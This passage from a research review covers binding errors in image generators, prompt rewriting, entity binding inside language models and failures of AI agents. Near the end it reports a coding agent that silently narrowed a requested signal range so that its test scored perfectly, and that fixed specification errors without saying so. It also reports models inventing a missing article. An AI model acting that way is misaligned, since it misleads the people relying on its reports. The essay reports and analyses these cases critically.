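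Neither remedy extends easily to relations. In "a dog chases a cat", no noun has a modifier, so SynGen's loss is zero whatever the picture shows. Keeping the attention for "dog" and "cat" apart would help produce two distinct animals but would not determine which one chases the other.

### Uneven training data

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, look for the cause in the training pictures. They assume that the text encoder and the image network can each represent roles, and that the difficulty is learning which role in the sentence matches which role in the picture. If so, two properties of the training data should matter. *Completeness* is the share of objects that appear at least once in a given role, averaged over the roles. *Balance* measures how evenly each object is spread across roles, using entropy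 scaled to run from 0 to 1. With two roles, an object has a balance of 1 if it is on top in half of its pictures, 0.47 if it is on top in 90%, and 0 if it is always on top.

An object can have different grammatical roles in two captions but the same position in both pictures. A collection might contain "a cat is on top of a mouse" and "a mouse is at the bottom of a cat". The cat is the subject of the first caption and comes last in the second, but it is on top in both pictures.

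Chang and colleagues trained small image generators from scratch on pictures of two stacked icons. They varied the number of different icons from 30 to 90 and controlled which icons appeared in which position. The test prompts asked for pairs that had not appeared in training. When some icons never appeared in one of the two positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and with smaller sets of icons it levelled off below 50%. When every icon appeared in both positions but unevenly, accuracy improved with better balance or more icons. Gaps in which icons filled which grammatical roles mostly just delayed learning.

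The share of all possible pairs that appeared in the training data predicted success poorly. Some complete and balanced collections led to perfect accuracy despite covering few pairs, while larger but incomplete ones failed. More pictures of cats chasing mice would therefore probably not teach a generator to draw a mouse chasing a cat.

These experiments are better causal evidence than ReBind that role bias comes from the training data, because they varied that data directly. Chang and colleagues also report that simple changes to the distribution of natural images improved generalisation without adding data. But the detailed evidence comes from stacked icons, and chasing involves pose and direction as well as position.

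### Information that the image network doesn't use

Adding T5 alongside CLIP's encoder has not eliminated binding errors, so CLIP's encoder can't be the whole problem. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors persist because the binding information is present but in the wrong form. T5 learned its vectors from text, and image networks are usually trained to remove noise, not specifically to connect the structure of a sentence with the structure of a picture.

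ORCA adds a second training signal to make that connection. It converts the T5 vector for a prompt into CLIP's format and subtracts the CLIP vector:

Δ = W z_T5 − z_CLIP.

The difference is meant to isolate what T5 records about the sentence and CLIP discards. A small network uses Δ to choose 64 directions within the image network's internal state. Along these directions, the state has to predict features that DINOv2, a separate vision model, extracts from the finished training picture. The total loss is

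L = L_diffusion + λ L_ORCA,

where L_ORCA is the squared prediction error and λ sets its weight. After training, the extra parts are no longer needed, so generating a picture costs nothing more.

DINOv2 is a reasonable source for the target, since Huang and colleagues found that its full grid of vectors holds nearly all the binding information in a scene. But ORCA keeps only the 64 directions in which the features vary most, which account for 37% of their total variation. Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why these directions should relate to binding.

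They trained three image networks with 130 to 458 million parameters. With ORCA, the largest reached an overall GenEval score of 0.291 after 200,000 training steps. The same network without ORCA scored 0.195 at that point and 0.247 after 400,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of pictures from the largest network that passed three parts of GenEval after 150,000 steps. REPA is an earlier method that also uses DINOv2 but chooses its target regardless of the prompt.

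| Training | Both objects present | Correct positions | Correct colours on two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| REPA | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| ORCA | 6.1 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

ORCA roughly tripled the scores for position and colour binding, but from a very low base. With GenEval's usual 400 pictures for colour binding, that is about 27 successes, up from about 9. These networks seldom drew both requested objects, so missing objects probably caused most of the failures. Colour binding improved proportionally more than the presence of both objects, as expected if binding got better, but each method had only one training run.

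In the main test of the mechanism, Hemmat and colleagues replaced Δ with T5 alone, CLIP alone or random input. The scores they reported got worse, but these measured how closely the generated images resembled real ones, not binding. ORCA is therefore a promising training method, but its results are weak evidence for the proposed explanation of binding errors. Nobody has yet applied the method to a large pretrained generator such as FLUX.

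Comparisons of text encoders give the diagnosis some indirect support. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), large language models did worse than T5 as encoders when the image network received only the vectors from their last layer. A more capable language model is evidently not enough if its output is in an unsuitable form. The choice of encoder still matters. In *DiT-Air* (2025), a language model gave the best GenEval scores, although CLIP did better on most other measures.

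### Why attributes improved before relations

Contrastive training alone can't explain why image generators got better at attributes before relations. It rewards CLIP no more for encoding which object is red than for encoding who is chasing whom, so a better encoder should help with both. Skewed training data better explains why particular relations fail, but attributes are unevenly distributed too, and recent models can still produce rare combinations such as a blue cow.

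In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) removed most of these complications by training image networks from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The prompts used three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. Coloured shapes have no usual arrangement for a model to fall back on. One set of networks received T5's vectors. Another received a fixed random vector for each word plus a marker of the word's position in the sentence, so it had no prior knowledge of language.

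Both sets learned the colours first, then the shapes, then the binding of colour to shape, and finally the spatial relation. Both eventually did well on all four. When the researchers removed the position markers from the random vectors, the prompt became an unordered set of words, and the largest network bound the attributes correctly in only about 42% of pictures and got the relations right in 21%.

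With random vectors, the networks used two cross-attention components to place objects. The first used the relation word at the very start of generation to mark where an object should go. The second later used that mark to draw the right shape there. Disabling the first component cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. This helps explain why relations are harder to learn than colours. A network can apply a colour wherever the object appears, but to get a relation right it has to place two objects before either has taken shape.

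The networks trained with T5 used a shortcut: they read the relation from the vector for the second shape, because T5 had already mixed information about the relation into it. Hiding the relation word made little difference, while hiding the second shape cut relation accuracy by 50%. The shortcut was fragile, since changing "is above blue circle" to "is above the blue circle", and making the same change for other relations, reduced relation accuracy from 81% to 50%, even though attribute binding rose from 82% to 89%. The same change did not reduce accuracy in networks with random vectors.

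This is stronger evidence than ORCA's benchmark gains that an image network can misuse information that is present in the text vectors. It also shows that relations can be more vulnerable than attributes even with the same encoder and training data. The best explanation for the order of progress is therefore that relations are harder for image networks to learn and are extracted less reliably from the text. Skewed data adds to the difficulty by favouring familiar arrangements. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from experiments with small networks and simple shapes, though Wang and colleagues found similar but weaker signs in PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator.

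Tests of recognition show a similar gap. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion into a classifier and trained it further on pictures of coloured shapes (*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, 2025). It picked the right label out of five 73% of the time for new combinations, but it and the study's two other models struggled with "left" and "right". CLIP's vectors for the two words were very similar.

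This order of difficulty isn't universal. An image generator used to build the benchmark in *Auto-Comp* (2026) had more trouble with the colours of several objects than with spatial relations. Those relations were limited to "over", "under", "to the left of" and "to the right of", so the result is weak evidence about actions such as chasing.

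## How users and automatic rewriters change the wording

Most people who get a wrong picture can't retrain the generator, so they change the prompt. *PromptCrafter* (2023) describes an early user study in which no participant got the desired image on the first try. Participants added, removed and replaced keywords in small steps, and many settled for a compromise because they thought a bigger change might cause more problems. A Stable Diffusion user in *Promptify* (2023) who wanted pink hair and got green added "green hair" to the negative prompt, a separate list of things to avoid.

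Revising prompts annoys many users. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, surveyed 143 people who used image generators at least once a month. Of these, 83% were at least occasionally frustrated by repeated prompting, and 70% by misinterpreted prompts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPTCHARM*, point out that users can't tell which words had an effect, so they don't know what to revise.

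### One request in seven wordings

In an invented example, a user wants a knight in red armour to hand a letter to a wizard in a blue robe. The generator swaps the colours and makes the wizard hand over the letter.

| Attempt | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a knight in red armour handing a letter to a wizard in a blue robe | Original request |
| 2 | a tall knight in shining red armour handing a sealed letter to an old wizard in a long blue robe | Adds detail |
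| 3 | a knight in red armour, red knight, handing a letter to a wizard in a blue robe, blue wizard | Repeats words |
| 4 | There is a knight in red armour. There is a wizard in a blue robe. The knight is handing a letter to the wizard. | Splits the sentence |
| 5 | There is a knight in red armour. There is a wizard in a blue robe. The wizard is taking a letter from the knight. | Changes the verb |
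| 6 | The same as attempt 5, plus "fantasy art, highly detailed, 8K" | Adds stock phrases |
| 7 | a knight in red armour and a wizard in a blue robe, fantasy art, highly detailed, 8K | Drops the letter |

The original request already specified every binding. The second attempt adds only details the user had not cared about, such as the wizard's age. Repeating words, splitting the sentence and changing the verb restate those bindings. Restating them can still help, because equivalent wordings sometimes produce different pictures, as DALL-E 2's trouble with "gave the woman a letter" showed.

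If the last attempt gets the colours right, the user may save the picture and stop. Anyone who later compares the picture with its prompt will find that they match perfectly, even though the user gave up on showing the handover.

### Successive prompts on Midjourney

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, studied how users' prompts change from one attempt to the next. They collected prompts that people had typed to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in a public chat channel in early 2023. After cleaning, the dataset contained 169,620 English prompts from 30,394 users. A program grouped consecutive prompts by the same user into one thread if they shared enough words to suggest the same intended scene, which produced 107,051 threads.

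Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, and users could request a larger version of any they liked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treated such a request as a sign of satisfaction. The table compares the prompts that led to a request, about a quarter of the total, with the rest. Stock words are terms such as "8K" that add little content. Syntactic depth is the number of levels in the prompt's grammatical tree, and perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under a language model, here GPT-2.

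| Average per prompt | User enlarged a picture | User did not |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Stock words, relative to length | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Repeated words, relative to length | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Syntactic depth | 6.19 | 6.00 |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

These differences are statistically reliable but small. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user would enlarge a picture 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

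In the 645 threads with at least ten attempts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that prompts became longer, more repetitive and syntactically deeper over the first ten. Stock words became more common after an initial dip, and the prompts' perplexity fell. When two people repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other, their descriptions usually get much shorter because both partners adapt. Midjourney did not learn from the exchange, so only the user could adapt.

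Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations and find some support for both. Users may notice that they left out details and add them, which would make prompts longer and deeper. They may also drift toward wording that the model handles well, which would explain the stock words, the repetition and the lower perplexity. If users do drift this way, a developer who trained a new model on these prompts could reinforce the old model's biases.

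The evidence for drift is weaker than the number of measures suggests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. Longer texts also give words more chances to recur. The study found that short prompts tended to grow and long ones to shrink toward a similar length. But because it grouped the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, random variation in length would produce the same pattern.

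Neither explanation fully accounts for the case of the knight and the wizard. That user left nothing out, yet the rewordings are longer and more repetitive, as they would be if the user were supplying missing details. *Position* (2026) interprets the same data as users moving down a "ladder of specification" toward fuller and even redundant descriptions. The study did not record what was wrong with each picture, so it can't show how many revisions were responses to misbinding.

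The logs also provide little information about people who stopped early. Threads with ten or more attempts make up only 0.6% of the total, and the average thread has 1.58 prompts. A thread with one prompt may come from a user who was satisfied, gave up, or never noticed that two colours were swapped.

### Revising a three-dimensional world

Observing people as they revise prompts can show why they stop. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) observed 24 people using Marble, a commercial system that turns text prompts into explorable 3D environments. Participants chose what to create, thought aloud, and revised their prompts until they were satisfied or wanted to stop. All were familiar with AI tools such as ChatGPT.

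Some participants began with a deliberately simple prompt to see how Marble would respond. When they revised it, they mostly added people, beach chairs, night-time and the like, and seldom specified the layout or scale, even when these were what had disappointed them. Marble also did not always follow requirements that participants did state. When one participant asked for "only one table and some sofa" with three people sitting on it, Marble did not reliably produce the requested number or arrangement.

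When small changes had no visible effect, participants tended to start again. When one participant found that his second world looked the same as the first, he wrote a new prompt from scratch and got exactly what he wanted. Over time, participants' prompts came to resemble the descriptions that Marble generated, with more terms for style, lighting and space. This fits a drift toward the system's wording, although Pyae only observed the change and gives no count.

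Participants in Pyae's study often stopped before they were satisfied. Each world took about 8 to 16 minutes to generate, some people could not find the controls for revising a prompt, and one ran out of credits before his third world. A log would record only that these users had stopped, not why. The study is small, most participants were students, and Pyae did not count binding errors separately.

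### How much rewording helps

To measure whether rewording improves a picture, researchers need to know what the user wanted. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, therefore gave people a picture to reproduce. They recruited 2,059 people for a preregistered online experiment in December 2023 and analysed data from the 1,893 who met its requirements. Each participant had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts for one of 15 target pictures, and the most successful 20% received a bonus.

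The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting every prompt, and participants did not know which system they were using. In the plain DALL-E 3 group, GPT-4 received a hidden instruction not to change prompts, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it. The researchers generated ten pictures for each prompt and used CLIP's image vectors to measure their average similarity to the target.

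People using plain DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, a gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the team ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. If Q(m, p) is the average similarity when model m draws prompts p, and p₂ and p₃ are the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, then

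Q(3, p₃) − Q(2, p₂) = [Q(3, p₂) − Q(2, p₂)] + [Q(3, p₃) − Q(3, p₂)].

The first bracket shows the gain from giving the old prompts to the new model, which was 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second shows the further gain from the prompts people wrote for the new model, which was 0.0079, or nearly all of the rest. Those newer prompts did not score significantly better than the old ones on DALL-E 2, so better wording helped only when the model could use it.

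Hidden rewriting cut the advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. Jahani and colleagues inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Rewriting may also have made it harder for participants to learn from mistakes, since they were judging their own wording by images made from GPT-4's. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the team did not rerun this group's original prompts without rewriting.

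Rewriting often raised scores on GenEval 2 and GenOlympiad, which check a picture against requirements that come from the prompt. In the experiment, the standard was instead a target picture that GPT-4 was not shown, so any detail it invented was likely to make the match worse.

The experiment is good evidence that people can improve their results by rewording, but it provides little evidence about binding. The score measures overall resemblance to the target, so a picture with two colours swapped could still score well. Jahani and colleagues also did not identify which kinds of rewording helped.

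### Rewriting by the system

In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the prompt and, much as a user would, can restate a binding in a form that the image network is more likely to follow. *Maestro* (2025) instructs its rewriter to add elements, emphasise existing ones, or move whatever was missing to the start of the prompt. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes its rewriter as "a translator, not an enhancer", which should clarify the user's intent without adding content indiscriminately.

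Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, designed a rewriter called TARA that uses a different remedy for each kind of error. It works in four steps:

1. The image generator draws the original prompt, and a judge model checks each atom.
2. TARA chooses a repair for each failed atom. For a wrong attribute, it puts the adjective next to its noun and repeats the link, as in "a bright red car, the car painted solid red". For a wrong relation it describes a layout, and for a wrong action it describes pose and contact.
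3. A language model combines the repairs into one prompt, and the generator draws a second picture.
4. TARA keeps the second picture only if more atoms are correct than in the first.

The table shows the percentage of correct atoms on one benchmark, DSG, averaged across four open image generators. VisualPrompter also checks a first picture but uses the same kind of repair for every error. TIPO and BeautifulPrompt are mainly designed to make pictures more attractive.

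| Prompt | Correct atoms |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 42.2 |
| TIPO | 58.9 |
| VisualPrompter | 70.8 |
| TARA | 76.4 |

Part of TARA's gain comes from having two pictures to choose from. The judge that chooses between them also does the final scoring, which favours TARA, but four other judge models also rated it above VisualPrompter. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, human raters preferred TARA's pictures to the originals for accuracy in 62% of cases and preferred the originals in 18%. With FLUX, the figures were 58% and 20%.

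Most individual repairs failed, however, and TARA kept about 22–30% of them, depending on the type of error. It beat VisualPrompter by about four points on both attributes and relations but did no better on actions, where the roles of agent and patient matter most. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) found a similar limit when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote prompts to make spatial requirements explicit. Rewriting helped with position, comparison and layout but did little for orientation, which must be right in a picture of one animal chasing another.

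A rewriter can also damage a prompt that was already clear. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) shows an automatic editor turning "a person with an umbrella is waiting by the building" into "a waiting by the building person with an umbrella" and adding stock phrases and artists' names. Scrambling the word order is especially risky when a prompt describes relations between objects.

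Sometimes a rewrite raises the score even though it changes the request. One prompt in the study by Liu and colleagues asked for a "few" white flowers and a "few" leaves. TARA changed this to exactly two flowers and exactly five leaves, numbers the user had not asked for, and the judge's score rose from 0.67 to 1.00. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) calls such unneeded changes "rewrite drift", and its method for training an image model separates them from the useful correction. A checker marks the exact phrase that the picture violates, such as "red car", and records what the picture shows instead.

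The most serious problem for binding arises when the rewriter misreads the prompt. Suppose a user asks for "the girl's brother's hat on a chair", and the rewriter expands this to "a girl's straw hat with a pink ribbon on a wooden chair". The new prompt names the wrong owner, but the image network may draw it perfectly, and the user sees only a picture of a hat. If the system checks the picture against the rewritten prompt, it will find no error. TARA avoids this problem because its judge works from atoms of the original prompt, although a mistake in extracting those atoms would have the same effect.

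### Asking before generating

A system can also ask the user what to draw. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, developed a method that asks multiple-choice questions illustrated with pictures. It first lists the features that the user has specified. A language model then proposes other features that might matter, such as lighting, and estimates how likely the user is to want each option. The method scores a question about feature v as

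α_v × H(v),

where H(v) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the answer and α_v is the feature's importance to the picture. It asks the question with the highest score. Suppose the main subject of an app icon has four equally likely options and an importance of 0.8, while the lighting has two equally likely options and an importance of 0.5. The scores are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the method asks about the subject first.

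The user clicks on one of several pictures meant to differ only in the feature in question. This choice goes into an editable list of requirements, which a language model eventually turns into a prompt. In one example, a 21-word request for a bedroom grew to 160 words.

Wen and colleagues tested the method with 128 people, half of whom answered questions while the other half wrote prompts by hand. Each person had up to 15 minutes to create a design of their own, such as a logo or a poster. Those who answered questions rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher and needed an average of 4.88 rounds of image generation, compared with 8.06 for the others. Reported workload did not differ significantly. Those in the question group answered about ten questions each, and the count of rounds excludes the pictures that illustrated them. The ratings are people's own impressions, and nobody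 checked the pictures for binding errors.

The method is designed for underspecified prompts. If the user asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, both colours are already on the list of requirements, so no uncertainty is left to ask about, but the generator can still swap the colours. Some participants reported wrong colours or small elements after answering the questions, and Wen and colleagues suggest that limits of the image model may be responsible.

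Users could catch a different error if the system showed them how it had interpreted the prompt. The agents built by Hahn and colleagues display a graph of the things in the planned picture, with their attributes and relations, that the user can edit before generation. If the graph attached the brother's hat to the girl, the user could correct the link. But the graph shows only the language model's interpretation, and the image network could still put the hat on the wrong child.

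## Binding errors in language models and agents

A language model must interpret a prompt before rewriting it, and an agent, a language model that carries out requests by calling software tools, must interpret a request before acting on it. Binding errors in generated images don't show that either one misreads its instructions, because an image generator can lose a binding while turning the words into an image, a step that doesn't exist when a model answers in text. Fluent text doesn't prove correct binding either, so a useful test needs an answer or action that changes when the binding changes.

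### How a language model links entities to attributes

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) looked for bindings in the internal vectors of LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. In a typical passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city as Bangkok, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

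Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same *binding ID*. If k is the number of the pair, the vectors for an entity e and an attribute a are

entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The first term identifies the person or country, and the second identifies the pair it belongs to. Alice and France have k = 0, while Bob and Thailand have k = 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same k as Bob.

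This account predicts that swapping the IDs will swap the answers. The researchers estimated b_A(1) − b_A(0) by subtracting the first country's vectors from the second's and averaging the difference over many passages. They added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand. The words of the passage stayed the same, but France now had Bob's ID, so the model should place Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the answers matched the original passage.

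| Change to the vectors | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because the second exchange restored the answers, as it should if the model only checks whether two IDs match. If the first exchange had simply damaged the vectors, the second should have made the answers worse. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

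The experiment deliberately caused misbinding while leaving every name and country in place. It shows what misbinding could look like inside a language model, but not that such errors occur spontaneously. Without the intervention, the model answered almost every question about two people correctly. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

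### Lists with many pairs

Two pairs are an easy case. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied longer lists in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier work had suggested that a model finds an answer by its position in the list, for example by looking up the second pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this explanation against two alternatives.

Their method uses two passages. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second passage, copied its internal state at the end of the question, and inserted that state into a run on the first passage. The model's answer in that run depends on what the copied state specifies.

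| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | Answer in the first passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

The reflexive mechanism works like a pointer to the answer. These models process text from left to right, so the vector for "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't contain anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model needs another way to retrieve "Tim", which the pointer provides.

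All three mechanisms mattered. In the most detailed tests, on a small Gemma model with 20 groups of items, position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the one that position indicated.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture with a score for each group i:

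Y_i = w_P N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L [i = i_L] + w_R [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by position, by the lexical link and by the pointer. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The other terms each raise the score of only one group. The similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's answer probabilities was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account reached 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely (0.50).

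In ordinary use, all three signals indicate the same group, so a blurred positional signal need not cause an error. The risk should increase when the sharper signals weaken. When the researchers spread 10,000 tokens of filler through the list, the lexical mechanism had less influence and the positional signal almost disappeared for most of the first half. A model in that state might well misbind by answering with an item from a neighbouring group.

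*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how quickly recall declines as the number of entities grows. In each trial, the model reads a list of K entities with one task each, along with some distracting text, and must name the task of one entity. The paper defines a model's threshold as the smallest K at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between its single-pair accuracy and chance (4%). For a model that is right 96% of the time with one pair, the midpoint is 50%.

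Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the threshold ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Size alone didn't guarantee a higher threshold, since the Pythia models' thresholds stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Training OLMo 2 to follow instructions left its threshold unchanged at 16.

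Someone who gives an assistant a list of assignments needs it to get far more than half of them right. Recall usually declined gradually as the load grew, so a higher standard means a much shorter list. Even on the steepest curve that Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted, a model's recall has dropped by 10% at about 30% of the load that cuts it in half.

These models are small, so the thresholds don't apply to current frontier systems. The scores also don't separate misbindings, where the model gives another entity's task, from answers that give a task that was never on the list.

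Training data may explain why some models bind more reliably than others. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports on networks trained from scratch to continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. In some training sets, each word appeared only as A or only as B. Networks trained on these sets with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on familiar patterns but failed when the test reversed the words' roles. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

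The failure resembles that of an image generator trained on images of cats chasing mice but not the reverse. Li and Webb also found that more varied data encouraged binding IDs to form in a task that linked entities to attributes. Signs of the mechanism appeared even in simple networks without attention. Large language models learn from far more varied text than these networks did, so they should probably make fewer role errors, but the study didn't test this on deployed models.

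An agent must also update bindings as things change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies components that language models use to work out what is in each box after a swap. The experiments cover a single swap between boxes with alphabetical names, whereas an agent organising files may move, add and delete many files.

### Grammar tests of reasoning models

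Other researchers have asked models directly about sentence structure. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting. The model gave reasonable answers to simple questions about pronouns, such as who "he" refers to in a sentence about Bill and Mary, but had more trouble judging whether sentences were grammatical.

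The main set had 16 sentences, many of them testing which noun a pronoun could refer to. The model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but accepted only two of the five grammatical ones. It therefore scored 13 out of 16, only slightly better than the 11 it would have got by rejecting everything. In another test, it correctly placed only one of ten borderline sentences in the "partially acceptable" category.

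The model made an error that directly concerns binding when it rejected "John likes Mary's picture of himself" on the grounds that "John" was too far from "himself". It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three subjects but only two verbs. When asked to draw the sentence's structure, it added a second "met" to supply the missing verb.

Murphy and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that such models lack a human-like grasp of how structure determines meaning. The set has only five grammatical sentences, and some are very odd. For example, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" makes sense only if Saul is a prize. The team repeated the prompts three times with similar results, but did not collect human judgements for comparison.

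A 2025 revision of *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers wrote 120 new problems so that models could not recall published solutions, and three linguistics graduate students graded the answers. Three-quarters of the problems concerned syntax and the rest sound patterns. Overall, o1 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

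One problem used the sentence "Eliza wanted her cast out", in which "her" can refer to a woman Eliza wanted expelled or mark the owner of a cast that Eliza wanted out. All four models recognised both readings, but only o1 drew a satisfactory structure for each.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both test whether a model can analyse language, which is a different ability from following it. A person who can't draw a syntax tree can still hand the right hat to the right child, and a model that can draw the tree may still act on the wrong reading. Both of the models tested are well behind current ones.

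### From reading to acting

A strict test of binding in action would use minimal pairs. Suppose a robot faces a table with a red cup, a blue cup, a red plate and a blue plate. One instruction is to put the red cup on the blue plate, and the other is to put the blue cup on the red plate. If the robot carries out the other instruction instead of the one given, it has swapped the colours. If it puts the red cup on the red plate when asked to put it on the blue one, it may have applied "red" to the plate as well. Dropping the cup is not a binding error. As with image generators, the test needs both instructions because a robot could get one right by a fixed default.

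Pairs of instructions with swapped names can also test software agents for binding errors. "Send Ana's report to Ben" and "send Ben's report to Ana" differ only in the order of the names, and the agent's action log records which file went to whom. The log is easier to score than a picture, which may not show who owns what.

Most studies of agents address broader questions than binding, and the failures they report need to be classified. Some come from underspecified requests. Others are cases of *goal substitution*, in which the system replaces the task with a different one.

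*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026) gives a clear example of goal substitution. Inguglia gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same written specification, which required them to hide 100 simulated black-hole signals in detector noise and check how many a search program could find. The program counts a signal as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio is above 8.

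For the second run, Inguglia asked for signals with ratios from 7 to 50, so that some could fall below the detection threshold. Codex used that range and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Claude Code used a range of 8 to 48 without reporting the change, and its search found all 100. The result looks better but is less informative, because the test no longer included signals below the threshold.

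Claude Code replaced a test of performance near the threshold with an easier one. This is not misbinding, because the new numbers were still the limits of the signal range. Inguglia describes the instruction as ambiguous because it did not specify how to treat the threshold, so the error is partly one of underspecification. But the range was explicit, and the threshold doesn't explain why Claude Code lowered the upper limit to 48. The agent also did not need a perfect score, since the specification required a detection rate of only 80%.

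In the first run, Claude Code had also silently corrected three mistakes in the specification, including files numbered from 0 rather than 1. Codex reported each mistake before fixing it. The study covers one simple pipeline and two runs, so it can't show how often either agent changes a task.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) examined a related problem on a larger scale. Its benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 queries that test for "intent hallucination", where a response may be factually accurate but doesn't answer the request. Some queries set several conditions, for example by requesting a list of explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Others ask about a set of texts but leave one out, to test whether the model detects the omission.

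GPT-4o satisfied every condition on 49% of the factual questions. When a necessary text was missing, it responded correctly only 6–12% of the time, depending on the task. Some models invented the missing article. Others, when asked to judge how well a response answered a query, instead judged how well it summarised the article.

Performance fell less consistently with added conditions than Hao and colleagues conclude. GPT-4o's success rate on history questions fell from 70% with up to four conditions to 43% with more, while on technology questions it rose from 42% to 53%. The study covers models from 2024 and no reasoning models.

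These failures are mainly omissions, inventions and goal substitutions. Models most often violated conditions about subjects and actions. Some of those errors could be reversed roles, but the published categories don't distinguish a reversed role from a missing one.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests how agents handle requirements that users leave unstated. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent has to connect the colleague's AirPods. It should also combine the left and right channels and centre the volume balance, although the user mentions neither.

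The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The scenarios test underspecification and are deliberately difficult, since the researchers discarded any that every frontier model passed. In 156 partly successful runs, they found three recurring problems, none of which was misbinding: agents explored too little, left settings incomplete, or failed to preserve existing ones.

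The AirPods scenario includes one possessive binding. The phone lists two sets, the user's and the colleague's, so connecting the user's own set would be a binding error. In the published example, the agent connected the colleague's set and then adjusted both audio settings. The binding was easy because the device name included the word "Colleague".

| Case | Main type of failure | Is it misbinding? |
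|---|---|---|
| Signal range changed from 7–50 to 8–48 | Goal substitution, with some underspecification | No |
| FaithQA: response ignores a condition | Omission | No |
| FaithQA: model invents a missing article | Invention in place of missing input | No |
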